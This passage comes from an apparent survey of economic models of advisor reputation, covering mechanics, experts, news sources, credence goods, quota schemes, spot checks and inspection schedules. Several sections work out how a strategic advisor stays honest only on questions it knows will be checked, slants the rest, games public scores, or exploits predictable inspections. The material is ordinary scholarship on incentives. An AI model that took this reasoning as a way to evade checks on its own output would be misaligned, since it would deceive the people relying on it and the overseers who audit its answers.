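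A patient advisor will try hard to avoid this fate, and *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that the effort can destroy the value of the advice. The paper introduced the car-mechanic game that reappeared in the work on fading records. Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Some mechanics are biased and always replace the engine. The others want exactly what the customer wants. Customers see which repairs a mechanic has done but never learn whether they were necessary.

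Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is a loss of 2. He needs the repair to be right at least two times in three. Biased mechanics are right half the time, so even if all the others are honest, customers stay away once the odds that the mechanic is biased exceed 2 to 1. Each engine replacement at least doubles those odds, since a well-meaning mechanic has reason to replace only half the engines, while a tune-up proves that the mechanic isn't biased.

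When customers put the odds that a well-meaning mechanic is biased between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, she has a reason not to replace an engine that needs replacing. Replacing it would help the customer, but she would then lose all her business. A useless tune-up harms this customer but convinces others that she is not biased, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the honest work that follows is worth up to 99 units to her, so she does the tune-up. Customers can work out that she will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, which makes her right only half of the time, so they stay away at odds above 1 as well.

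The same argument applies to a mechanic with odds between ½ and 1, because one engine replacement would raise her odds into the range where customers stay away. It applies again between ¼ and ½, and so on. After eight steps it covers even a mechanic who customers think has only a 1 per cent chance of being biased. No customer ever hires anyone, although 99 mechanics in 100 want to do the right repair.

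As in the models of honesty, the advisor's motives are hidden, but here the well-meaning type causes the harm. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, groups the result with Morris's model of the advisor who shades the truth to avoid looking biased, because in both the desire for a good reputation encourages the wrong kind of effort. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that receivers in such games can decline to take part, and that every action that would make them want to take part may also look like the action of a bad type.

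The two-by-two advice game avoids this problem because honest advice there is evidence only in the advisor's favour, whereas an honest mechanic must sometimes recommend the same repair that biased mechanics always recommend. Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss if they all have long-run objectives. For example, the owner of a fleet of taxis has reason to keep a mechanic through several engine replacements to find out what she is like, since he will benefit from the knowledge.

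### When following the advice hides whether it was right

Receivers who do act on advice decide how to carry it out, which affects how much the result reveals. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study an expert who must certify a project before a client can start it. Success requires both a sound project and effort from the client. Nobody, including the expert, knows whether her ability is high or low. She cares about her clients' profits and her income from other work, which rises with her reputation.

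They ask whether making projects cheaper to carry out leads the expert to certify more of them. Lowering the fixed cost can't make her certify fewer, because the project is worth more and its result is as informative about her as before. Lowering the cost of effort also makes clients work harder, so a failure is more likely to mean that the expert misjudged the project than it would if the client had put in little effort.

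Suppose that 90 per cent of the projects certified by high-ability experts are sound, compared with 60 per cent for low-ability experts, and that an expert's reputation for high ability is 50 per cent. Success raises it to 60 per cent however hard the client works. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 50 per cent chance of success, failure lowers the reputation to 44 per cent. If the cost of effort falls by a third, the client works 50 per cent harder, the chance of success rises to 75 per cent, and failure lowers the reputation to 37 per cent. The variance of the expert's next reputation therefore roughly doubles.

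An expert who dislikes uncertain income may prefer to stay silent. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that, for some combinations of preferences and effort burdens, an expert certifies projects when the burden is heavy and withholds every one when it is light, even though each project would then be more productive. This can happen at any discount factor, though they don't claim that it usually does. It depends on the expert's aversion to risk. If her satisfaction rose in proportion to her reputation, she would certify every project that clients were willing to carry out.

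If the public could learn about an expert only from the projects she certifies, it would never learn the ability of one who stays silent. Lukyanov and Vlasova therefore add a small chance in each period that the quality of her other work becomes public. The expert still stays silent early on, and her clients still bear the loss, but information about her other work accumulates and eventually reveals her ability.

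It may take a long time to learn an expert's ability from occasional reports. Suppose that good work appears 90 per cent of the time from an expert of high ability and 60 per cent of the time from one of low ability. If the expert in fact has low ability, it takes about fifteen reports, by a relative-entropy calculation, to move from even odds to odds of 99 to 1 that she does. If a report arrives in one period out of a hundred, that takes about 1,500 periods, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a payoff that far away is worth less than a millionth of the same payoff today. So a low but steady rate of outside reports is enough for the long-run theorem to hold, but it does little for the clients whom the expert is advising now.

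Heeding a warning can make it hard to tell whether the warning was correct. In *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026), a technical adviser warns successive teams of engineers that the standard method may be too weak for a project. When a team uses the standard method anyway, the project fails if the warning was correct and succeeds if it was wrong. When a team heeds the warning, it pays for a more intensive method that always works, so the project's success doesn't show whether the extra expense was necessary. In that case, only an occasional outside review gives any evidence about the adviser.

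The model is unusual because teams inherit practical knowledge. Engineers who have watched the previous team use the standard method can use it with little effort, while others must first work it out again. Suppose that a warning from a high-ability adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and one from a low-ability adviser 50 per cent of the time. Suppose also that an experienced team tries the standard method if it thinks the warning is less than 75 per cent likely to be right, and an inexperienced team only if it thinks this is less than 65 per cent likely.

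If an adviser's reputation is 35 per cent, any team will try the standard method despite her warning, which is only 64 per cent likely to be right. If the project then fails, as she warned, her reputation rises to 49 per cent. Her next warning is 70 per cent likely to be right, so an experienced team would test it but an inexperienced one would not. A test might raise her reputation to 64 per cent or lower it to 16 per cent.

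Lashkery and Lukyanov construct an equilibrium in which the adviser avoids such a test by holding back the next project, so the team that would have learned the standard method never sees it in use. When the adviser returns with another project, the new team finds the old method too hard to reconstruct and heeds the warning. She pauses because doing so destroys the know-how needed to check her advice. If that know-how survived the pause, she would prefer to release the project immediately. The record of past results remains complete and public throughout, but new results become harder to produce.

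The adviser's protection is temporary because the occasional reviews continue. If her ability is low, they eventually reduce her reputation enough for teams to try the standard method again. Lashkery and Lukyanov establish the equilibrium for one numerical example and others close to it, which shows that an adviser could profit from such a pause but not that this is common.

Reputation in this model again concerns the quality of the adviser's judgement. Since she doesn't know her own ability, holding back a project gives no evidence about it, and her reputation stays the same during the pause. A strategic adviser knows that it slants its advice, so if it holds back more often than an honest adviser would, its silence is evidence of the slant. The other half of the mechanism also applies to strategic advisers. A contractor who earns more from the intensive method could issue false warnings,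 and every client who heeded one would get a successful project and no sign of having been cheated.

### When only some slants come to light

Feedback can also favour the advisor by recording good conduct more reliably than bad. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study this in an online market where a seller describes each refurbished phone as good or faulty. They model honesty differently from Cripps and colleagues, in that buyers have no belief about the seller's type. Instead, buyers see a public score, a moving average of past conduct, and take it to be the rate at which the seller admits to faults.

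When the seller admits a fault, the score rises. When it conceals one, the score falls only if somebody detects and reports it. An undetected lie leaves the score as it was. If the seller admits a share h of faults and buyers detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles around

h ÷ (h + γ × (1 − h))

If the seller admits half of the faults and buyers detect one lie in five, the score settles at 83 per cent. At this detection rate, the gap between the score and the share of faults admitted is widest when the seller admits 31 per cent of faults and scores 69 per cent.

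Buyers who trust the score make bad purchases. If half of all phones are good, a buyer who sees a score of 83 per cent believes that a phone described as good is 86 per cent likely to be good, but the true figure is 67 per cent. If he gains 1 from a good phone and loses 3 on a faulty one, he expects to gain from buying but loses a third of a unit on average.

Unlike a reputation in the disappearance theorem, this false impression can last forever. Informative feedback arrives in every period, but the score doesn't combine it as Bayes' rule would. Arcaklioglu and Eksin measure how much the seller gains from this by comparing these buyers with others who know the detection rate and correct for it. When buyers make that correction, the seller gains nothing by managing its score, and its best policy is either always to be honest or always to deceive.

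They also asked whether the seller should build up a high score and then exploit it, as strategic advisors do when receivers see only recent answers. If the score adjusts slowly, no such cycle earns more than holding the score at one well-chosen level. The results differ because these buyers take the score at face value, whereas receivers in the models with short records try to infer what the advisor will do next. Cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal, since the seller can save its lies for the busy months.

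The correction that protects buyers requires them to know the detection rate. A seller with a score of 83 per cent is honest 20 per cent of the time if buyers detect one lie in twenty, 50 per cent if they detect one in five, and 71 per cent if they detect half. Buyers can't tell these sellers apart by score alone, however many transactions it is based on. They would need a separate estimate of how many lies go undetected, which would require somebody to inspect phones that nobody had complained about.

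## Advice on questions that are never checked

Buyers of refurbished phones can discover a fault by using the phone, but other advice can never be checked. A patient who recovers after an operation can't learn whether she would have recovered without it, and a client who settles a lawsuit on his lawyer's advice never finds out what the court would have awarded. The receiver gets no feedback on such advice, whether it was honest or slanted, so identification fails and the theorem of Cripps and colleagues doesn't apply. An advisor can therefore keep an undeserved good reputation forever.

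### Honesty where it shows

Suppose the truth always comes out on 90 per cent of questions and never on the other 10 per cent, and everyone knows which are which. The strategic type answers every checked question honestly and slants its answer to every unchecked one. Both types then produce the same feedback, so receivers can't learn which one they have. An advisor that starts with a reputation of 60 per cent and answers 1,000 questions will have a perfect record on the roughly 900 that are checked, and its reputation will still be 60 per cent.

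With the payoffs in the original table, neither side has a reason to change. On an unchecked question, a receiver who follows the advice earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and one who ignores it earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The strategic type earns 2 on checked questions and 3 on unchecked ones, an average of 2.1. If receivers permanently ignore an advisor they have caught, an advisor who slants a checked answer gains 1 immediately but loses 1.1 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 9.9, compared with 9 when receivers checked everything. The chance to slant unchecked answers therefore makes the advisor slightly more careful on checked questions, because its reputation is worth more.

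An advisor with a reputation of 40 per cent does worse if receivers know which questions are unchecked, because they will ignore its advice on those and follow the rest. If only the advisor knows, receivers follow all its advice, because they calculate that any given answer is honest with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94 per cent. That is correct on average, but on the unchecked questions the probability is 40 per cent.

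Receivers can easily read too much into such a record. Suppose a receiver believes that the strategic type would slant a random tenth of its answers, without knowing which ones receivers will check. Each honest answer to a checked question then multiplies the odds that the advisor is honest by 1 ÷ 0.9, and 100 of them multiply the odds by about 38,000. The receiver becomes practically certain of the advisor's honesty, even though either type would have given those answers.

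If feedback on the checked questions is noisy, the argument of Cripps and colleagues should apply to those questions taken alone, so a strategic advisor with only its reputation at stake will eventually slant some of them too, and receivers will recognise its type. A fine for slanting checked questions can prevent this, as in the earlier example of a professional body. The advisor then stays honest on every checked question for ever and slants all the others. Good supervision of checkable advice can therefore preserve a false reputation, because it removes the misconduct that would have revealed the advisor's type.

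### Agreeing with the audience

Receivers who can't check an answer think better of its source when the answer matches what they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that news organisations that want to look accurate therefore slant their reports towards their customers' existing beliefs, even if they have no political aims of their own.

A small example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that good sources always know the truth and report it. Ordinary sources have evidence that points to the right answer 75 per cent of the time, and care only about looking like good sources. Readers think half of all sources are good, and that the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70 per cent of the time.

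Good sources therefore report "yes" 70 per cent of the time. If ordinary sources report their evidence, they report "yes" 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a source that reports "yes" is good with probability 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6), or 54 per cent, and one that reports "no" with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or 43 per cent. So an ordinary source whose evidence points to "no" looks better if it reports "yes", even though it believes, after allowing for its own errors, that "no" is 56 per cent likely to be right.

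Readers who understand this will give a source less credit for reporting "yes" and think less badly of it for reporting "no". When ordinary sources suppress a quarter of the evidence that points to "no", they report "yes" 70 per cent of the time, as often as good sources do, so neither report changes a source's reputation.

Ordinary sources are now wrong 26 per cent of the time instead of 25, so overall accuracy hardly suffers. The harm is concentrated in cases where readers expect the wrong answer. When the true answer is "no", an ordinary source now reports "yes" 44 per cent of the time, up from 25, so readers lose most of the benefit of a second opinion when they need it.

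Feedback weakens the incentive to suppress contrary evidence because, in this example, a source that turns out to be wrong is shown not to be a good one. If the truth comes out 30 per cent of the time, ordinary sources suppress about 16 per cent of their contrary evidence. If it comes out more than 61 per cent of the time, they suppress none. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less slant where customers have independent evidence of the truth, and they find that competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce slant.

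If the truth never comes out, the example has other equilibria. An ordinary source could ignore its evidence and report "yes" on a random 70 per cent of questions without affecting its reputation, because readers can only judge how often it gives each answer. Even a small chance that the truth will come out gives the source a reason to use its evidence.

*Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) studies the same temptation in politics. An executive who wants a second term knows more than voters do about which policy will work, but she may choose the popular policy even when her own information favors another. Whether she does depends on how competitive the election is and how likely voters are to learn the policy's consequences before they vote.

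The example above shows why it matters how close the race is. Suppose voters re-elect any incumbent they consider at least 50 per cent likely to be competent, and assume that incumbents choose what they think is right. An incumbent who starts at 50 per cent rises to 54 if she makes the expected choice and falls to 43 if she doesn't, so the choice decides whether she is re-elected. One who starts at 80 per cent ends at 82 or 75 and wins either way. One who starts at 20 per cent ends at 23 or 16 and loses either way. These last two will do what they think is right if they care at all about good policy.

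An expert can avoid a test by advising against a start-up, but sources that advise on questions that are never checked face no test whatever they report. They are biased towards whichever answer the audience already favours. An honest source that reports an unwelcome truth loses reputation, and no later result will restore it.

### Counting the answers

An advisor who slants every unchecked answer in the same direction risks losing their reputation even if the truth never comes out. Suppose receivers know that buying is the right choice on half of the unchecked questions, and the strategic type always recommends it. Each recommendation to buy is then twice as likely from the strategic type as from the honest type. After ten in a row, the odds that an advisor with an initial reputation of 60 per cent is honest fall to about 1 to 680.

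Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, study how to discipline an expert whose advice nobody can ever check. They note that an expert who praises everything will eventually lose influence, because the decision maker knows that reports should on average reflect the quality of the people or projects the expert evaluates. Their model has no honest type. The expert sees a new state of the world in each round, the receiver sees only the expert's announcements, and neither observes payoffs.

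Their main example works as advice about purchases. Half of the purchases on offer are good and half are bad, at random. The advisor always wants the client to buy, but it minds less if he refuses a bad purchase. With their free parameter set at 1.5, the advisor's payoffs are:

| | Client buys | Client refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Good purchase** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bad purchase** | 2 | 1.5 |

The client earns 1 on average if he always buys, and 1.5 if he buys only the good ones. In a single round the advisor would recommend everything, so the client would ignore the advice and buy.

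The simplest remedy takes two rounds. The client follows the advisor's recommendation in the first round, then does the opposite of what he did in the first, whatever the advisor says. If the advisor recommends a bad purchase in the first round, it gains 0.5 immediately. But the client will then refuse in the second round, which gives the advisor an average of 1.25 instead of 2, a loss of 0.75. The advisor therefore does better by being honest at any discount factor above two-thirds. A patient client earns close to 1.125 per round, the average of 1.5 from the good advice and 0.75 from the second round. If he buys in the second round when he should refuse, the advisor sees it and never gives him useful advice again.

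With longer blocks, the client ignores the advice on a smaller share of questions. In a block of 100 questions, he follows the advice until he has bought 50 times or refused 50 times, then makes the other choice for the rest of the block. The advisor can't change how many purchases he makes, only which ones. It loses 1 when he refuses a good purchase and 0.5 when he refuses a bad one, so it wants him to refuse the bad ones. With honest advice, the client reaches one of the limits with about 8 questions left on average. In a block of 10,000 questions, about 80 are left, which is less than 1 per cent.

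The advisor may not be perfectly honest in this scheme, because it cares slightly more about early rounds and so could use up its "buy" recommendations too soon. Renault and colleagues show that any best reply to the client's rule must still be truthful most of the time, with high probability, if the block is long and the advisor patient enough. The idea of rationing what people can report comes partly from Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), which showed that requiring reports on many separate decisions to match the expected frequencies can make people nearly truthful.

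The scheme relies on the advisor seeing whether the client follows its advice, which it often can't. A doctor, for example, may not know whether a patient takes the tablets. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies the case where the advisor sees neither the client's choices nor its own payoffs. The client still counts messages in blocks, and when one message has used up its quota, he acts as if he had received a different one.

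Jain finds that such quotas can leave an advisor much better off than in a single exchange, because receivers have more reason to believe it. In one example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Only one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if he enacts the second reform, 1 if he enacts the first, and nothing if he enacts neither. The lawmaker gets 4 from the good reform, nothing from the other, and 3 from the status quo, so he enacts a reform only if he is at least 75 per cent sure it is good. In a single exchange, the think tank can get no more than 1 on average. If each reform has a quota of one half, it can report truthfully and average 1.5.

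The think tank's best quota is to recommend the second reform two times in three, although that reform is good only half of the time. One in four of those recommendations is then wrong, so the lawmaker is only just willing to follow them. The think tank earns 1.67 and the lawmaker earns 3.33. The lawmaker would earn 4 under truthful advice and 3 if he never listened. A receiver who counts answers can therefore enforce how often each one is given, but the frequency that the two sides settle on may favour the advisor.

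Researchers disagree about whether receivers would enforce quotas. Near the end of a block, the quota may require the lawmaker to act against a recommendation he has every reason to believe, and nobody would know if he ignored the quota. Jain accepts that he could gain by doing so, but uses a form of equilibrium in which players may pass up small gains. The gain is small because the forced choices become a negligible share of a long block.

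In *Goodwill in communication*, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) model a long relationship in which the quality of advice and the extent to which the decision maker follows it stay private. As Kivinen and Kuzmics point out, the two sides therefore share only the history of messages. Kuvalekar et al. prove that the relationship is equivalent to a single exchange in which the advisor can also "burn money", meaning that it can destroy a limited amount of its own payoff along with its message. In the long relationship, the advisor burns goodwill by sending messages that leave it with a less favourable future.

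In the purchase example, suppose the advisor loses 0.75 in later goodwill each time it recommends buying. It gains 1 from recommending a good purchase and only 0.5 from recommending a bad one, so it recommends only good purchases. Any loss between 0.5 and 1 would make it honest. This works because the advisor gains more from a good purchase than from a bad one.

A broker who earns the same commission on every purchase is harder to discipline. If the commission is worth more to him than the goodwill he loses by recommending a purchase, he will always recommend buying, and if it is worth less, he never will. He gives informative advice only if the two are equal, and then the lost goodwill cancels everything he gains from having clients believe him. This fits a result Jain attributes to Kuvalekar and colleagues, that repetition doesn't raise the payoff of an advisor whose preferences are the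 same in every state. Jain's quotas, however, give this kind of advisor the most he could earn even if he could commit himself in advance. The disagreement depends on whether a receiver would keep following a rule that occasionally leaves him slightly worse off when nobody else can see him break it.

### Right frequencies, wrong cases

A receiver who counts answers can't tell whether the advisor gave them to the right questions. The purchase example worked because the advisor preferred that the client refuse the bad purchases. Suppose suppliers of bad products pay an extra commission, so that a refused bad purchase leaves the advisor with 0.5 instead of 1.5. Under the quota, the advisor earns 1.25 on average by advising honestly, but 1.5 by recommending all the bad purchases and warning against all the good ones. The client then hears "buy" exactly half of the time, as he expects, but earns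 0 on average, when he would have earned 1 by buying everything.

The general condition in Renault and colleagues is that telling the truth must be at least as good for the advisor as any reassignment of the truthful answers that keeps their frequencies the same. Under further assumptions, every equilibrium between very patient players satisfies this condition.

The think tank is a borderline case because it cares only about which reform the lawmaker enacts, not which one is good. With a quota of one half for each reform, it would get 1.5 whether its reports were truthful, chosen by coin toss, or always wrong, while the lawmaker would get 4, 2 and 0 respectively. Truthful advice is an equilibrium, but only because the think tank would neither gain nor lose by departing from it.

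More detailed statistics help if successive questions are related. If a market that is rising this week will still be rising next week two times in three, honest reports should match the previous week's two times in three, while reports picked at random would match only half the time. In an example from Jain with this degree of persistence, the advisor must repeat each odd round's message in the following even round, and the receiver stops listening for good if it ever fails to. By reporting the wrong state, the advisor would gain 0.5 in the odd round but lose 0.83 in the even one, because the false report would still mislead the receiver when the advisor wanted him well informed. The receiver earns 2.33 per round, compared with at most 2 if he only counted how often each message came up.

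No test of this kind can detect an advisor who invents a series of cases with the same statistical pattern as the real one and reports on that instead. Renault and colleagues allow for this in their analysis by letting the sender replace the true states with artificial ones. The relative entropy between this advisor's messages and an honest advisor's is zero, so the messages don't help a receiver identify the advisor's type, just as they didn't on the 90 per cent of questions where both types were honest.

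Receivers also need to know how often an honest advisor would give each answer. If an honest advisor would recommend buying 50 per cent of the time and a slanting one does so 55 per cent of the time, each answer provides about 0.005 nats of evidence, and a receiver needs about 920 answers to move from even odds to 99 to 1. If he thinks that 55 per cent of the purchases might be good, he can't tell from the same answers whether the advisor is slanting. A university that grades thousands of students a year could plausibly know these frequencies precisely, but a client who asks a solicitor about his own affairs is much less likely to.

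### Credence goods

Many receivers see a result but can't use it to answer the question they needed advice on. A car owner knows that his car runs after the repair but not whether it needed a new gearbox. Economists call such services *credence goods*, a term Darby and Karni introduced in 1973. They distinguished these goods from search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, and experience goods, such as wine, which he can judge after consuming them. The buyer of a credence good knows how satisfied he is but can't judge whether he received the kind or quality he needed.

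Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways to cheat a buyer who can't tell what work he needs. A mechanic can do too little, so that the car still doesn't work (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or charge for work she didn't do (overcharging). The buyer notices undertreatment but not the other two, because the car works and he can't tell that the bill is too high.

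They cite field evidence that sellers respond to these opportunities. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. This suggests that surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to patients who can judge the advice, though doctors' families may also differ in their health or attitude to surgery.

To separate the possible causes, Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a serious problem or a minor one and didn't know which. He saw the seller's prices for both treatments and decided whether to trade. If he didn't, he and the seller earned 1.6 each. If he did, the seller learned what the problem was and chose a treatment. The major treatment cost her 6 and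 solved either problem, while the minor one cost her 2 and solved only the minor problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Afterwards he saw his payoff but wasn't told what the problem had been.

The experiment varied four conditions, each either present or absent, which made 16 combinations:

- Liability: the seller had to solve the buyer's problem.
- Verifiability: the seller could charge only for the treatment she had provided.
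- Reputation: buyers could recognise the sellers they had dealt with before, though they didn't see how those sellers had treated others.
- Competition: buyers could choose among the four sellers after comparing their prices.

Standard theory predicts that the market collapses without any of these. A self-interested seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, so the buyer gets 10 only half of the time, or 5 on average. In whole units, he will pay at most 3, which leaves him 2, because paying 4 would leave him 1 and he gets 1.6 by staying out. At a price of 3 the seller would earn only 1, so she prefers not to trade. Theory also predicts that either liability or verifiability is enough for full efficiency, and that reputation alone changes nothing. With a known last round, the seller will cheat in that round whatever she has done before, so good conduct in the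 round before it earns her nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The next table shows the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved, counting only earnings above the 1.6 each could get without trading.

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability or verifiability** | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
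| **Verifiability only** | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| **Liability only** | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| **Liability and verifiability** | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Without liability or any of the other conditions, sellers undertreated 53 per cent of the buyers who had a serious problem, and buyers earned 1.00 per round on average, less than if they had never traded. With liability they earned 2.12, even though sellers charged higher prices.

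Reputation alone raised the share of buyers who traded from 45 to 63 per cent, but sellers undertreated them just as often (56 per cent). Sellers' earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21, while buyers still earned less than they would have by staying out. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to recognise sellers may make buyers too trusting.

Reputation did reduce overcharging, from 88 to 62 per cent, although buyers can't detect it. A likely reason is that a seller who charges the lower price shows buyers that she isn't overcharging, much as a mechanic who does a tune-up shows that she isn't one of those who always replace the engine. A seller who provides the right treatment for a serious problem can't send such a signal, because a solved problem looks the same to the buyer whether it was serious or minor.

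Dulleck and colleagues also offer undetected cheating as one explanation for why their result differs from that of Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who found that reputation had a large effect in a similar market for experience goods. That market is the special case in which every buyer has a serious problem, so buyers always find out when a seller provides the cheap treatment. In the credence goods market, half of the buyers have a minor problem, and having it solved doesn't show them how the seller would have treated a serious one.

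However, the experiment is a weak test of long-run reputation. Buyers who could recognise sellers but not choose among them met each seller only about four times in 16 rounds, and had a serious problem in about two of those meetings. The theorems concern hundreds or thousands of rounds. Dulleck and colleagues themselves ask whether reputation would matter more if buyers could see how a seller had treated everyone else.

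Verifiability failed for a different reason. In theory, a seller sets prices of 6 and 10, which earn her 4 from either treatment, so she has no reason to recommend the wrong one. But sellers posted equal-profit prices only about 4 per cent of the time, and when they did, they overtreated 40 per cent of buyers with minor problems, at no gain to themselves. Dulleck and colleagues think many sellers care how their earnings compare with the buyer's. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem earns 6 from the cheaper one and 2 from the more expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can equalise their earnings by overtreating him.

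Sellers' concern for others also helped buyers. With none of the four conditions in place, 27 per cent of sellers provided the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds, although the rules did not reward them for it. These sellers closely resemble the honest type in the models of reputation. About as many sellers always provided the cheap treatment. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) later reused the same costs and values in a one-round market where language models could act as sellers.

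Liability worked in the laboratory because the experimenters knew every buyer's problem and could enforce the rule perfectly. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory, someone has to be able to prove the result, and they ask how a court could establish whether someone is in pain. Even in the laboratory, liability covered only failures that the buyer would have noticed. When liability was the only condition present, sellers who provided the cheap treatment still charged for the expensive one 75 per cent of the time.

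## Ways to create feedback: spot checks, comparison and consistency

When feedback doesn't arrive on its own, someone has to produce it, which usually takes time or money. They can check a few of the advisor's answers, ask whether the question had an answer at all, compare the advisor with others, or test whether its answers are consistent. Each method rewards something slightly different from honesty, and a strategic advisor can exploit the difference.

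### Spot checks

A *spot check* is a costly verification of a randomly chosen piece of advice. It adds one factor to the deterrence condition for late results. If the result of a check comes out promptly, a strategic advisor stays honest as long as

gain from the slant ≤ share of answers checked × added chance of a bad result × loss of reputation

Suppose a reputation is worth 50 times the gain from one slant, which is about what an advisor with a discount factor of 0.98 loses if its audience leaves permanently. If a slant raises the chance of a bad result by 0.6, receivers need to check only 1 ÷ (0.6 × 50), or about 3.3 per cent of answers. A reviewer who examines the advice itself, including what the advisor knew at the time, may do better than one who looks only at the outcome. The table gives the share of answers to check at this reputation value.

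| Gain from the slant | Check compares advice with a noisy result | Check always exposes a slant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 2% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% |
| 20 | 67% | 40% |
| 40 | Not even 100% is enough | 80% |

The figures in the middle column assume that one bad result ends the advisor's reputation. Receivers who use Bayes' rule wouldn't react so strongly to one bad result from a well-regarded advisor. A supervisor could commit to dismissing the advisor after one bad result, but honest advisors would then be dismissed for mistakes. If 3.3 per cent of answers were checked and one honest answer in ten turned out wrong, an honest advisor would last 300 questions on average. Checks that can distinguish slanted answers from honest mistakes avoid this problem.

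Deterring an advisor from slanting its answers takes far fewer checks than recognising one that slants them. Receivers who check 3.3 per cent of answers would need about 8,100 questions to recognise an advisor who slants a tenth of its answers. Deterrence doesn't need a long record of checks, because it depends on what the advisor expects to happen. But like the fines for slanted advice, it doesn't reveal the advisor's type to receivers.

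Spot checks work only if the advisor doesn't know which answers receivers will check. Suppose it can tell that receivers check half of its questions 6.6 per cent of the time and never check the other half. The average is still 3.3 per cent, but the advisor will slant every answer in the unchecked half. Receivers therefore need to meet the necessary rate for each kind of question that the advisor can distinguish, including the kinds that are hard to check.

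### Random or regular inspections

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when a regulator should inspect a firm if inspections are costly. The firm's quality is high or low and changes by chance, though effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't see quality, so the firm earns more when they believe it is high. Each inspection reveals the true quality to them. The regulator wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

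The firm is rewarded for effort today only at the next inspection, and the value of that reward falls during the wait because the firm discounts the future and quality may change by then. Suppose the value falls by 63 per cent for each year of waiting, and effort is worth its cost only if at least half of the value remains on average. With a fixed schedule, the firm is least motivated just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so the regulator must inspect at least every 8.3 months. If inspections are equally likely on any day, one a year on average is enough. The fixed schedule wastes resources because it gives the firm more motivation than it needs as the next inspection approaches.

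Regular reviews are better if the regulator mainly wants information. A random inspection may come soon after the last one, when quality has probably not changed, so the regulator may learn little from it. If both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues prove that the best policy may combine regular and random inspections. With the same numbers, the regulator could leave each firm alone for about five months after an inspection, inspect 49 per cent of firms at the end of that period, and inspect the rest at random, at an average rate of once a year. Firms would then go about eleven months between inspections on average.

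In this model, a firm can't produce quality overnight, but an advisor can slant an answer on Monday and be honest on Tuesday. An inspector who checked only Tuesday's answers would learn nothing about Monday's, so the "window dressing" that Varas and colleagues associate with fixed dates would be much worse. The remedy is to inspect past answers. Varas and colleagues mention that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors in the United States, inspects audit firms every year or every three years, depending on their size, but evaluates a random sample of past audits. The firms know when the inspectors will come but not which audits they will open.

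Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator can commit to its policy. Without that commitment, a regulator that expects everyone to be honest would expect its next check to find nothing, and would rather save the cost. They suggest that a regulator with many firms can solve the problem by inspecting a fixed share of them in every period.

The case for random inspections also weakens when the inspected agent can voluntarily disclose its own lapses. In that setting, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find in *Relational enforcement* that inspections at regular intervals achieve the most compliance. The inspector suspends them while the agent admits to being out of compliance.

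### Checking the question

Advisors can't know the answers to many questions. For example, a company may ask a consultant how customers would respond to a higher price when its data can't show this. An honest consultant would say so. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) ask what makes experts admit ignorance when they care mainly about appearing competent.

In their model, a competent expert learns the answer to every answerable question and recognises the unanswerable ones. An incompetent expert learns nothing and can't tell the two kinds apart. Suppose that half of experts are competent, 40 per cent of questions are answerable, and the answer to any question is "yes" 60 per cent of the time. If experts always told the truth, admitting ignorance would lower an expert's reputation for competence from 50 to 37.5 per cent, because incompetent experts would have to do so more often.

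Backus and Little prove that checking the answer later never gets an expert to admit ignorance. An expert who doesn't know and guesses "yes" will be right 60 per cent of the time, and then looks certain to be competent. If the guess is wrong, the receiver learns only that the expert didn't know, which admitting it would also have revealed. The expert's reputation therefore falls no lower than 37.5 per cent after a wrong guess, and guessing gives an average reputation of at least 75 per cent.

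The proof relies on restricting what receivers may believe. A competent expert with an unanswerable question has the same information about the answer, and the same prospects, as an incompetent one. Backus and Little argue that receivers therefore can't take a wrong guess as a sign that the expert is incompetent rather than that the question is unanswerable. If they could, experts would sometimes be honest even when receivers later learn only the answer.

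Checking whether the question was answerable affects the two kinds of expert differently. A competent expert who gets an unanswerable question knows the check will reveal this, which would excuse her for not knowing but expose a guess. An incompetent expert doesn't know what the check will show. The next table shows how experts who don't know the answer behave in equilibrium, assuming they also care slightly about the receiver's decision.

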